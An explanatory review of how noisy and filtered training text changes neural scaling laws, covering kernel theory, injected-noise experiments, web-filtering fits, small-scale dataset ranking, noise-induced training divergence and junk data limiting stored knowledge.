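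The crossover is compatible with the D/σ² formula, in which noise does not change the exponent, because the exponent changes only between the effectively noiseless regime and the noisy one. In the theory of Cui and colleagues, the excess error is roughly the sum of a term that grows with the penalty, λ^(2 min(r, 1)), and a noise term, σ²λ^(−1/α)/n. When λ balances the two terms, the error depends on n and σ² only through the ratio n/σ². In the noisy regime, doubling the noise variance therefore has the same effect as halving the data, as in the D/σ² formula.

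Even perfect prose is noisy in the statistical sense, because the next word is partly unpredictable. If language models respond to noise as kernel methods do, they are already in the slow regime when they train on clean text, and garbled text should mainly raise the coefficient. This prediction rests only on an analogy, but experiments on text can test it.

Cui and colleagues tested their exponents on three real datasets: 70,000 handwritten digits (odd or even), 14,702 pictures of clothes (T-shirts or coats) and 21,263 superconducting materials, whose critical temperature the method had to predict. They added Gaussian noise to the answers. They predicted the exponents by estimating α and r from the data and the answers, not by fitting the error curves. For the digits with one of the kernels, α was 1.2 and r was 0.15, which gives an exponent of 0.36 without noise and 0.26 with it.

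Without a penalty, the error reached the predicted plateau on both sets of images when the noise was strong, and on the clothing images a single curve showed the fast fall followed by the plateau. The evidence is weaker when the penalty is tuned. The error on the digit images seemed to follow the noisy rate at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the error on the clothing images followed the noiseless rate throughout, and the two predicted rates for the superconductor data were too close to tell apart. With a tuned penalty, the error clearly passed from one rate to the other only on synthetic data.

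*Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar crossover when the method predicts a category instead of a number. For the ridge version, though, noise raises the exponent instead of lowering it. The excess error on noisy labels falls with twice the exponent that applies to clean labels, so in the example with α = 2 and r = 0.5 the exponent is 2/3 instead of 1/3. The error on clean labels approaches zero in proportion to the square root of the mismatch between the learned function and the true one, while the error on noisy labels approaches a floor above zero, and its distance from that floor is proportional to the mismatch itself.

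The error floor can be high. If the noise variance is a tenth of the signal variance, even a perfect classifier disagrees with nearly 10 percent of the noisy labels. A steeper exponent therefore doesn't mean that noise has helped, and comparing exponents is of little use without knowing the floor that each curve approaches. Cui and colleagues also compared their rates with results on real images, but those images had clean labels, so the comparison doesn't test the crossover.

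### Where the exponents come from

Kernel theory takes α and r as given, but other theories try to derive a model's scaling exponent from simpler properties of the data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, the error comes from random variation between finite samples. In the resolution-limited regime, the examples are too sparse to show the fine detail of what the model must learn, and the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways examples vary.

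The reason is that D examples spread through a space of d dimensions lie about D^(−1/d) from their neighbours, so halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples. If a network draws roughly straight lines between neighbouring examples, its error grows with the square of the distance and its squared loss with the fourth power, so the loss falls as D^(−4/d). On this account, an exponent β of 0.37 would mean that text has about 11 effective dimensions.

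Another family of theories derives scaling laws from the frequencies of words or facts. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word occurs about 1/k times as often as the most common one. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) cites proofs of scaling laws under this assumption for very simple models that predict each word from the one before. The basic argument assumes that the k-th most common fact in a corpus has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that a model learns a fact the first time it appears in training. After D examples, the model has probably learned the facts down to about rank D^(1/(1+a)). The remaining facts make up a share of the text proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)), so the scaling exponent β is a/(1+a). A β of 0.37 would require an a of about 0.59.

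Neither argument has a term for noise, but we can infer from each what noise might do. In the frequency argument, if a tenth of the examples are random and the model learns nothing from them, it has nine tenths of the data left to learn from. This raises the data term by 4 percent and leaves the exponent unchanged. In the geometric argument, noise could scatter the examples in directions where clean text doesn't vary. The data would then seem to have more dimensions, and the exponent would fall.

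### Noise added to text

The first controlled evidence on text came from machine translation. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that moderate noise mainly shifted the curve of test loss against dataset size and hardly changed its exponent. Increasing the number of sentence pairs by a constant factor can therefore compensate for moderate noise.

Subramanyam and colleagues tried to turn this into a general law with an explicit term for quality:

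L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Here Q is the quality score, which equals 1 for clean data, in which case the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. The new exponent, γ, sets how strongly lower quality raises the loss. At any fixed Q, the data term is a constant divided by D^β, so the formula assumes that noise changes only the coefficient, not the exponent β.

To estimate γ, they trained small models on two tasks. For English-to-German translation they used 500,000, 1 million or 2 million sentence pairs from the web, and for language modelling 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4. They corrupted 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50 percent of the examples by replacing half the tokens in each, with blanks for translation and with random tokens from the vocabulary for C4. They ran each combination of dataset size and noise level three times, for 63 runs per task.

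The best fit was β = 0.25 and γ = 0.17 for translation, and β = 0.40 and γ = 0.40 for language modelling. For language modelling, γ was nearly the same at two sensible learning rates (the size of the steps in training), but it fell by more than half when the rate was too high and almost to zero when it was too low. A badly trained model can therefore look robust to noise simply because it has learned little even from the clean text.

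Since both values of γ are well below 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that effective data shrink more slowly than quality, so that models are more robust to noise than classical theory suggests. They attribute this to redundancy in language, because a half-spoiled sentence still carries some usable context. But γ alone is the wrong number to compare with 1. The data term can be rewritten as

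B/(D^β Q^γ) = B/(D · Q^(γ/β))^β

which shows that the effective data are D · Q^(γ/β). The exponent that matters is therefore γ/β. An appendix to the same paper in fact defines γ as β times the exponent of the effective data, but the main text compares γ itself with the classical values.

Subramanyam and colleagues don't divide their published constants, but doing so gives a ratio of 0.69 for translation and 1.01 for language modelling. At these ratios, spoiling half the examples reduces the effective data to 62 percent for translation and 50 percent for language modelling. The claim that effective data fall more slowly than quality therefore holds for translation, but for language modelling they fall roughly in proportion to quality. The claim has some support for language modelling on text from outside the training source, where the ratio was a little lower, about 0.84 or 0.86 depending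 on the fitting method.

Even these figures make the models look more robust to noise than they are, because Q counts examples and each spoiled example keeps half its tokens. At Q = 0.5, only a quarter of the tokens are spoiled, but the corpus loses about 38 percent of its value for translation and half for language modelling. This disproportionate loss is not surprising for language modelling, where each random token is a wrong answer for the model to learn and also part of the context for the tokens after it.

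The classical benchmark also needs correcting, because Subramanyam and colleagues approximate the factor for flipped labels, (2Q − 1)², by Q². At Q = 0.9 the exact factor is 0.64, while Q² is 0.81 and Q⁴ is 0.66, so the exponent should be about 4 near clean data. Both tasks are far more robust to noise than this exponent implies. However, flipped binary labels are a harsh standard, because a flipped label is the opposite of the truth, while a random word leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

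The measured losses also raise a doubt about the formula itself. The table gives the language-modelling results, averaged over the three repeats, and its last column shows the gap that the fitted constants imply.

| Training tokens | Loss, clean | Loss, half the examples spoiled | Measured gap | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
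| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The formula fits well up to 1 billion tokens, but at 10 billion the noise raises the loss by almost twice as much as the formula predicts. Interpolation between the clean runs, with the fitted value of E as the floor, suggests that the noisy corpus is equivalent to a clean one about half its size at 1 billion tokens and only about a third its size at 10 billion. If that trend continued, a fixed multiple of text would no longer be enough to offset the noise. In translation, the formula instead overestimates the gap between clean and noisy runs, predicting 0.16 nats at 2 million sentence pairs when the measured gap is 0.11.

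Three dataset sizes are too few to establish a change of exponent, and the language-modelling result has another possible explanation. Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one size of model per task, so their fit can't separate the model-size term A/N^α from E and treats the sum as a constant. A small model that uses some of its capacity on noise might level off at a higher loss, and the effect would show most clearly with plenty of data, when the data term is small. Their law assumes that noise doesn't interact with model size in this way. Researchers have also reported shifts in the exponent from tests on filtered and unfiltered web text, but they didn't control the noise in those tests.

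### When the share of noise grows with the corpus

In all these experiments, the share of noise stays fixed as the corpus grows. When a developer is running out of good text, the share of noise rises as the corpus grows, because each new batch has to come from pages that an earlier, stricter filter rejected.

Yang derives the point at which such growth stops paying. The analysis concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and gives a bound on the excess error in the data-limited case that is proportional to

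ξ²/D

where ξ² is the variance of the noise and D the amount of training data. This is the classical D/σ² in another form. If ξ² stays constant, doubling the data halves the bound. If ξ² grows in proportion to D, or equivalently if ξ grows with the square root of D, the bound stays where it is and added data bring no guaranteed improvement. If ξ² grows faster still, the bound gets worse.

The formula for flipped labels illustrates this. Suppose a dataset grows in equal slices while its overall error rate climbs from 5 to 10, 15 and 20 percent. One slice is then worth 0.81 clean slices, two are worth 1.28, three 1.47, and four only 1.44. The fourth slice does slight harm even though most of its labels are correct.

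The share of noise can't grow at this rate for long. For the overall share to start at 5 percent and rise in proportion to the amount of data, successive equal slices must contain 5, 15, 25 and 35 percent noise, reaching 95 percent in the tenth. After about a tenfold expansion, there would be no good text left to add. If the share of noise rises more slowly, adding text still helps, but less than it would otherwise.

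Yang's proof also makes strong assumptions. It assumes the network's weights barely move from their starting values during training, which excludes much of what real networks learn, and it bounds a squared error instead of the loss that language models minimise. Yang therefore presents the experiments as a check on the general pattern, not the exact exponents.

In one set of experiments, Yang further trained the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 0.5 to 2 million very simple short stories, with noise that grew more slowly than the threshold. In the noisier of two schedules, a mask token replaced 10 percent of the tokens in the first quarter of the stories and 28 percent in the last. As the data grew, the loss fell from 1.88 to 1.73 nats, compared with 1.59 to 1.44 on clean stories, so the gap stayed at about 0.29 nats. This agrees with the theory in that more data still reduced the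 loss when noise was below the threshold. But the bound also implies that noise should raise the loss by less as the data grow, and the results showed no sign of that.

Yang tested the threshold on the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models, using up to 16 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. The "threshold" schedule spoiled 5, 15, 25 and 35 percent of the tokens in successive quarters, while the "beyond" schedule spoiled 5, 20, 50 and 95 percent. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

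| Noise | 4 million tokens | 8 million | 12 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 2.72 | 2.71 (interpolated) | 2.69 |
| Threshold, mask tokens | 4.08 | 3.85 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| Threshold, random tokens | 3.92 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 4.02 |
| Beyond, mask tokens | 3.98 | 3.95 | 3.89 | 4.06 |
| Beyond, random tokens | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.97 | 4.03 |

Yang judges the breakdown mainly by the gap in loss between the noisy and clean runs. With mask tokens at the threshold rate, that gap shrank from 1.27 to 1.07 nats and was levelling off, which Yang interprets as the predicted stall. But the loss itself kept falling, and by more than on clean text, so added data were still helping. Random tokens at the same nominal rate did stop the improvement. Yang attributes this to random replacements being effectively noisier, because a model can learn to expect a mask token but can never predict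 a random one.

The increases in loss are hard to tell from chance variation. Both schedules corrupt 5 percent of the first quarter, so at 4 million tokens the "threshold" and "beyond" runs with the same type of noise should have the same loss. They differ by 0.10 nats for mask tokens and 0.06 for random ones. The largest rise from 12 to 16 million tokens is 0.17 nats, in the run whose last quarter was 95 percent mask tokens, and the other two rises are 0.11 and 0.06. Something other than the noise rate must also account for much of the damage, because corrupting 5 percent of the tokens raised Pythia's loss by more than 1.1 nats, whereas masking at the same rate raised GPT-2's by only 0.14.

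## Do the same scaling laws hold for real web text?

Noise that researchers inject at random mostly raises the coefficient of the scaling law's data term and leaves its exponent nearly unchanged. Real web text seems to behave differently. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) filtered, deduplicated and rewrote Common Crawl pages and found that every constant in the scaling law changed, including the exponents (*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*). If they are right, no fixed multiple of extra text makes up for web noise, and the best dataset in a small experiment may not be the best in a large one. Their fits are uncertain, though, and researchers disagree about how far to trust small experiments on data.

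### Twenty-three versions of one crawl

The collection, called QualityPajama, starts from about 3 trillion tokens of English text in RedPajama-V2, from pages that a simple language model had scored as most like Wikipedia. Filtering produced fourteen of the datasets. The first filter removes offensive pages, and the second removes pages with signs of junk, such as placeholder text or stray program code. The pipeline then branches. One branch sorts pages by PageRank, a score based on the links that lead to a page. Another removes duplicates, either exact copies only or near-copies too, and then sorts pages by average sentence length. For the other nine datasets, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages as encyclopedia-style articles, lists of questions and answers, or textbook chapters. The team used these rewrites alone or mixed with the original text.

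Ardalani and colleagues trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. The longest runs used 40 billion tokens of filtered text, or 200 billion in the rewriting experiments. No run repeated any text, and the full pipeline keeps only about 1 percent of the pool, so the pool had to be very large. They measured the loss on held-out web pages and on 16 kinds of English text from the Pile, a public collection of books, papers, emails and other sources. For each combination of training set and test set, they fitted the Chinchilla law, in which A and α set the size term and B and β set the data term. They adjusted all five constants at once, starting from the revised values.

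### Exponents and coefficients move together

The table shows one set of fitted constants. The first three datasets add filters one at a time, and the last two each apply a different next step to the third.

| Dataset | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Junk patterns also removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
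| Then high-PageRank pages only | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Or then exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Removing offensive pages raised α and lowered β, so on these fits the loss falls faster with model size and more slowly with data. The coefficients A and B moved in the same directions as their exponents. Across all the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β, where 1 means the same order. So a filter that raises an exponent, which lowers the loss, usually also raises its coefficient, which increases the loss. Some of this correlation may come from fitting errors rather than the text, because over a limited range of data, a steep curve with a large coefficient passes close to the same points as a flatter curve with a smaller one.

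The exponents do not change steadily as filters are added. α jumps at the first filter, then falls at the next. Deduplication lowered α from 0.39 to 0.34 compared with the dataset it started from. Ardalani and colleagues describe α as rising again after deduplication, but they are comparing deduplication with the PageRank filter, which belongs to the other branch. After deduplication, β falls slightly in the fits above but rises from 0.195 to 0.209 in another table of exponents in the same paper.

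Theories that derive the exponents from properties of the data don't explain these changes. If junk makes text appear to have more dimensions, removing it should raise the exponents, but both fell slightly when the junk patterns were removed. Word frequencies don't explain the changes either. The steepness of their decline from common to rare words had a correlation of −0.37 with α and almost none with β.

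Changes in the exponents also affect how a developer should divide compute between parameters and tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows with compute C as

D/N ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β))

For the starting set this exponent is about 0.05, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters by less than a quarter. After offensive pages are removed, the exponent is about 0.40, and the same increase in compute raises the ratio more than sixfold. Extrapolated to the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the best ratio differs by up to 182-fold between datasets. If so, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would hold only for some filters. But the extrapolation is very long, since Llama 3.1 405B took about 20,000 times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, the top of the range for filtered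 text.

### No dataset is best everywhere

The ranking of the datasets depends on the test text. Ardalani and colleagues ranked the datasets by each fitted constant on every test set and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between test sets ranged from 0.32 (for β) to 0.46 (for α) for the filtered datasets, and from 0.54 (for E) to 0.91 (for B and β) for the rewritten datasets. The rewritten datasets may be easier to rank consistently because rewriting changes text much more than switching filters does. Rankings by loss could agree better across test sets than these rankings by fitted constants.

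The ranking also depends on which resource is limited. With 1 trillion tokens and a model of unlimited size, the constants in the table give the deduplicated set the lowest loss of the five, about 1.9, and the set without offensive pages the highest, about 4.6. With 1 billion parameters and unlimited text, the set without offensive pages has the lowest loss, about 0.9, and the deduplicated set ranks third. Neither limit is a realistic training run, and 0.9 is suspiciously low, at about half the irreducible loss in either Chinchilla fit.

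Finally, the ranking changes with scale because the fitted curves cross. The curves predict that the starting set will do worse than the high-PageRank set at first and later overtake it. With the rounded constants in the table, the crossing could lie anywhere from about half a trillion to 30 trillion tokens, well beyond the longest runs in the study. Mohri and colleagues saw a reversal in actual training runs. Their strictest filter might have lost only because it left so little text, so they tested it with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The unfiltered pool and the looser filters still beat it once the models were large enough and trained long enough.

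Some of the savings that Ardalani and colleagues report look too large. Removing exact duplicates deleted 17 percent of the text and, by their estimate, cut the compute needed for a given loss a hundredfold. Their curves fall with compute at an exponent of about 0.11, so a hundredfold saving implies that the reducible part of the loss dropped by about 40 percent, which is hard to believe for such a small deletion. Pages with high PageRank scores were better training text than pages with low ones, but keeping only the high-scoring pages was no better than ignoring PageRank.

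### Why injected noise is a poor guide

In a typical controlled experiment, researchers corrupt examples at random, regardless of topic, and test the model on clean text from the same source. This noise reduces the information in the corpus without changing its subject matter, so it makes sense to describe the damage as a loss of effective data. Subramanyam and colleagues proposed a law of this kind, which gives a corpus one quality score regardless of what the model is for.

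Web noise has more structure. The same template can appear on millions of pages, and junk is more common on some sites and topics than on others, so removing it changes the mix of topics in the corpus. For example, a filter that deletes pages containing curly brackets removes both stray JavaScript and programming tutorials. This probably helps a model tested on novels, but it removes some of the most useful pages for a model tested on a programming forum.

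A change in the mix of topics can alter the fitted exponent even if noise leaves each topic's exponent unchanged. Suppose a test set contains two topics, and with more data the loss falls quickly on one and slowly on the other. The average loss is the sum of two power laws, which is not itself a power law. A single power law fitted to it has an exponent between the two, closer to that of the topic contributing more to the reducible loss. A filter that removes most of the text on the slow topic increases that topic's share of the loss, which lowers the fitted exponent.

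Any filter that makes the corpus less like the test text also raises E, the lowest loss a model can reach on that text. When Ardalani and colleagues let the size coefficient A vary with the amount of data, adding web text tended to raise A for tests on mathematics, code and foreign languages, and to lower it for tests on general English. More web pages may therefore do little for specialised text, or even make a model worse at it. However, Ardalani and colleagues set this version of the law aside because a simpler one did almost as well.

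### How a small experiment picks the wrong dataset

Two invented datasets show how a crossing misleads. With D in billions of tokens and the model large enough to ignore its size, let the losses be

- dataset P: 2.0 + 1.0/D^0.2
- dataset Q: 2.0 + 1.5/D^0.3

| Tokens | Loss with P | Loss with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 10 billion | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| 100 billion | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| 10 trillion | 2.16 | 2.09 |

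The curves cross where D^0.1 = 1.5, at about 58 billion tokens. A developer who tests both datasets at 10 billion tokens will choose P, which leads by a comfortable 0.12. At 10 trillion tokens Q is ahead, and P would need about 132 trillion tokens to match Q's result.

Extrapolating from runs at two small sizes doesn't reliably show which dataset is better at a larger scale, because the answer depends on Q's irreducible loss, which those runs barely constrain. Q's disadvantage shrinks from 0.50 at 1 billion tokens to 0.12 at 10 billion, which suggests that Q may eventually overtake P. But if Q's irreducible loss were 2.1 instead of 2.0, its curve could pass through the same two measurements and reach a loss of 2.17 at 10 trillion tokens, slightly worse than P.

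Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real models in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using separate samples of 128 training runs each. The curves agreed near the data but differed widely in their estimates of the irreducible loss and their predictions for much larger models.

### Are the shifts an artefact of the fit?

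The same weakness is the main objection to QualityPajama. Its irreducible loss (E) of 0.05 can't be right for English text when both Chinchilla fits estimate it at around 1.7 or 1.8, even allowing for different test sets. When E is too low, the other terms in the fit have to account for loss that hardly changes with scale, so they fall more slowly and their exponents are lower. Different errors in E could therefore look like differences between datasets.

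In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues applied the standard fit to 299 pairs of training and test sets, with about 40 measurements per pair. It put E below 0.1 in 59 percent of the pairs. This failure was most common when there were few measurements or the test text was unlike the web. Even when the test text came from the training source, the fit put E at zero unless it included models of at least 2 billion parameters and runs of at least 5 billion tokens.

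They then refitted the law with a penalty that pulls E towards

0.05 × (H + KL) × ln 2

where H is the entropy of the test set's token frequencies in bits, and KL is their divergence from the frequencies in the training set. The penalty is stronger when the two sets differ more. It reduced the share of near-zero values from 59 to 3.3 percent, and the differences between filters remained in the same general pattern. The refit also predicted measurements left out of the fit better in 98 percent of pairs.

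This is good but not conclusive evidence that the near-zero floors don't explain everything. The target for E depends on the training set through KL, so the refit itself introduces a difference between datasets. The target is also low. If H were 11 bits and KL 1 bit, it would be 0.42 nats, a quarter of the Chinchilla values.

The training set-up is a separate reason to doubt the fits. Every model used the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, and processed about a million tokens per update. A run on 100 million tokens therefore had only about 100 updates, and its high loss may reflect too few updates as much as too little text. The best learning rate can also differ between datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original dataset gave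 better results at one common learning rate and worse results at a slightly higher one. Some of the apparent effect of the text on the fits could therefore come from a poor match between the text and the training settings. It is plausible that web filtering changes more than a single coefficient, but the size of the change in any exponent is uncertain.

### How well do small runs rank datasets?

Developers can rarely afford to train a full-sized model on every candidate corpus, so they compare corpora by training small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often these comparisons identify the corpus that produces the better larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with 100 tokens per parameter. They then used the smaller models to predict how the 1-billion-parameter models would rank by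 average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus in about 80 percent of pairs, against 50 percent for guessing. That leaves about 60 wrong choices among the 300 possible pairs.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes and extrapolating. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. Ardalani and colleagues, by contrast, recommend scaling curves over small-scale comparisons. Both could be right about the cases they studied. Few curves may cross between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so extrapolation adds error and corrects few rankings. When compute grows several thousandfold, crossings matter more, but extrapolation is also less reliable.

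Better measurements of small models have so far helped more than better curves. A small model often scores near chance on a benchmark, so a developer can't use the score to judge its training data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead gave small models worked solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model. They checked how often each next token was among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving common tokens more weight. On the DataDecide corpora, this measure ranked over 85 percent of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's training compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. The measure also beat rBridge, the method of *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), at almost every compute budget. However,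 Patel and colleagues picked it as the best of 80 measures after seeing the results, so the 85 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. For ranking corpora, they also tested only fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

Wang and colleagues object to the target that such studies use. *DataDecide* trained its models with the same settings on every corpus, whereas a developer would tune the final model to the chosen data. In their own study of 23 datasets, they tuned each large model separately. With ordinary learning rates, the rankings from small models had a correlation below 0.75 with the rankings of the tuned models. With rates 10 to 100 times lower, the correlation rose above 0.92. They explain this with a single training step of size η, which changes the loss on the test text by roughly

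−η g_test · g_train + (η²/2) g_train · H g_train

where g_test and g_train are the gradients (directions of steepest increase) of the loss on each text, and H here is the curvature of the test loss. At a tiny η only the first term matters. It measures how far learning from the training text also improves predictions on the test text, and this seems to carry over between model sizes better than the curvature term does. The method covers only a single pass over the data, which is a serious limit when text is scarce and developers repeat it.

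Repeating data can make predictions from small models inaccurate. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) used models of about 35 and 50 million parameters to predict how many passes an 80-million-parameter model should make over its data. Extrapolation gave 24 passes, and reusing the 50-million-parameter result gave 16, but 8 worked best. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes also beat 16 in all twelve paired comparisons.

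Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, but become accurate only after a tuning search over about 256 settings at each size. They recommend such small experiments only for comparing model designs trained on the same data. In that case, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so loss is a fair way to choose between designs. Models trained on different corpora can have the same loss but different abilities, so a developer who picks the corpus with the lowest predicted loss may not get the most capable model.

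## Which kinds of noise harm a language model?

The harm from noise depends on its kind as well as its amount. Separate documents of random tokens mostly waste training steps, but random tokens inserted into good text can make training collapse. Text full of useless facts can leave a model with less room for useful ones. False statements can change a model's answers on a subject while hardly affecting its average scores.

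### Random text

Random text does little damage when it stays apart from good text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter copies of GPT-2 on OpenWebText with 1, 5 or 20 percent random tokens. OpenWebText has 8 billion tokens and is much cleaner than the Common Crawl pool to which Mohri and colleagues added shuffled and random text. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2 percent with 5 percent noise and by about 1 percent with 20 percent noise. Long training probably helped. At the stated batch size, each run covered the corpus more than 20 times, so even with 20 percent noise, the model trained on every clean page many times.

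Random tokens can harm a model mostly by taking the place of real text. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, trained 160-million-parameter models on C4 and replaced some training sequences with random tokens. After 20,000 steps, the loss on clean text was 3.506 nats without noise and 3.656 when half the sequences were random. A model trained for only 10,000 steps, all on clean text, reached 3.627. So 0.121 of the 0.150-nat increase comes from having half as much real text, and only 0.029 from the noise itself. Discarding another 15 percent of the clean text would raise the loss by roughly as much as the noise did.

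Noise scattered within documents does more damage per token. In the C4 experiment by Subramanyam and colleagues, corrupting a quarter of the tokens roughly halved the effective data. In Guo's runs, half the tokens had to be random to cause a similar loss.

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that clean text and noise never share a context. If so, a model with unlimited capacity could learn both without any conflict, because noise never follows a clean beginning. A real model might give up some accuracy on clean text to predict the noise better, but this would be a bad trade. A random token can take about 50,000 values, so lowering the typical probability of the right clean token by ε raises that of the right noise token by only ε/k, where k is very large. Let α be the share of noise, and let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives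 to the next token of clean text and of noise. The trade reduces the overall loss only if

α > k p_n / (p_c + k p_n)

For example, if p_c were 0.05 (a loss of 3 nats) and k p_n were 0.1, noise would have to make up more than two thirds of the corpus before the best model changed at all. The argument applies only to the best possible model, not to how training reaches it. It also doesn't cover noise inside a document, such as a broken quotation in the middle of a good article, where random tokens do follow clean ones.

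The theory predicts that noise does less harm when it is easier to guess. Ru and colleagues tested this with noise drawn mostly from about 2,000 neighbouring vocabulary entries. As predicted, the loss on clean text was lower than with uniform noise.

They also claim that noise can hurt later tasks even when the loss looks good, but the evidence for this is thin. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its output for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2 percent after clean pretraining and 71.3 percent with 20 percent uniform noise. It fell only with the easier noise, to 69.8 percent, and that drop disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, models trained with noise had a slightly lower loss than the clean model.

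### When noise makes training collapse

A 1 percent rise in the loss is a small problem compared with divergence, in which the loss climbs during training and doesn't come back down. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* that random tokens can cause divergence. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the data mixture for Meta's Llama 4, with random tokens mixed into each document. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Because whether a run diverges depends heavily on chance, they repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. No run on clean text diverged.

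Three features of the noise or the model made divergence more likely:

- **Few distinct noise tokens.** In a 540-million-parameter model with 55 percent noise, runs diverged more often as the number of distinct noise tokens fell from 200,000 to 5. It made almost no difference whether those five tokens were common or rare in ordinary text. Real noise often has a small vocabulary too, since the long codes that identify files and software versions use only digits and a few letters.
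- **Insertion.** Noise placed between the original tokens caused more divergence than noise that overwrote them.
- **Depth.** Widening a 10-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters had little effect, while adding layers at a fixed width raised the divergence rate sharply. At 5 percent noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 percent of runs.

That last figure comes from 3 of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. The trend across many depths and noise levels is stronger evidence than this single result. Zhang and colleagues also set the learning rate with a method designed mainly to keep it suitable as models get wider, which may have favoured width over depth.

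They report these patterns without explaining them, but attention offers a plausible explanation. In an attention layer, each position in the text gets a score, called a logit, for every earlier position, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each. When noise is inserted, the original words all remain, so a model can predict well if it learns to skip the noise. Five tokens that keep recurring are easy to recognise, and training may push the scores to extremes to separate them from real words. When noise overwrites the original words, a model gains less by skipping the noise. Noise drawn from a large vocabulary is harder to recognise. A deep model has more attention layers in sequence, and a failure in one affects all the layers after it.

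Very large attention logits are known to destabilize training, because they make a position take nearly all its information from a single earlier one. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest logit after 1,000 steps can help show why a run failed. Noise caused divergence only in settings where this value exceeded about 1,800. For divergence caused by a high learning rate on clean text, the threshold was about 4,000, which the noisy runs never reached. If a run fails with a value between the two, the cause is therefore probably the data. The thresholds held for several model sizes, but they depend on when the logit is measured. Earlier work on learning rates measured it at step 2,000 and put the threshold at 10,000.

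It is hard to say how often web noise causes such failures in practice, because the noise in these experiments was synthetic and often far heavier than anything likely to survive filtering. In the runs used for the diagnosis, the 540-million-parameter model never diverged at 30 percent noise and always did at 70 percent. The peak learning rate of 0.0185 was also high, though the way it was set makes it hard to compare with ordinary rates. The models also lacked query-key normalisation, which keeps attention logits from growing too large. Adding it prevented every divergence, even at 70 percent noise.

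But normalisation doesn't make noisy text as good as clean text. Even in runs that stayed stable without it, more noise meant a higher loss on clean tokens. The results are also compatible with the mild effects Ru and colleagues saw, since their study used a small model, at most 20 percent noise, and tokens from the whole vocabulary.

### Text that is not worth remembering

A page can be fluent and accurate and still teach a model nothing useful. In an early study of this problem, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birthday, university, employer and other details at random, so they could calculate how many bits of fact a model had stored. Without junk in the training data, a model stored about 2 bits per parameter if it saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter if it saw each fact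 100 times.

They then drew seven eighths of the training tokens from junk biographies of 100 million other people. Most of these people never appeared in a given run, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. It still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as a model trained without the junk.

More exposure helped a great deal. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, the model trained with junk stored a third as much as the clean model did with 100 exposures. With 1,000 exposures, it stored about three quarters as much. But when both models had 1,000 exposures, junk still cut the stored knowledge by a factor of about 2.6.

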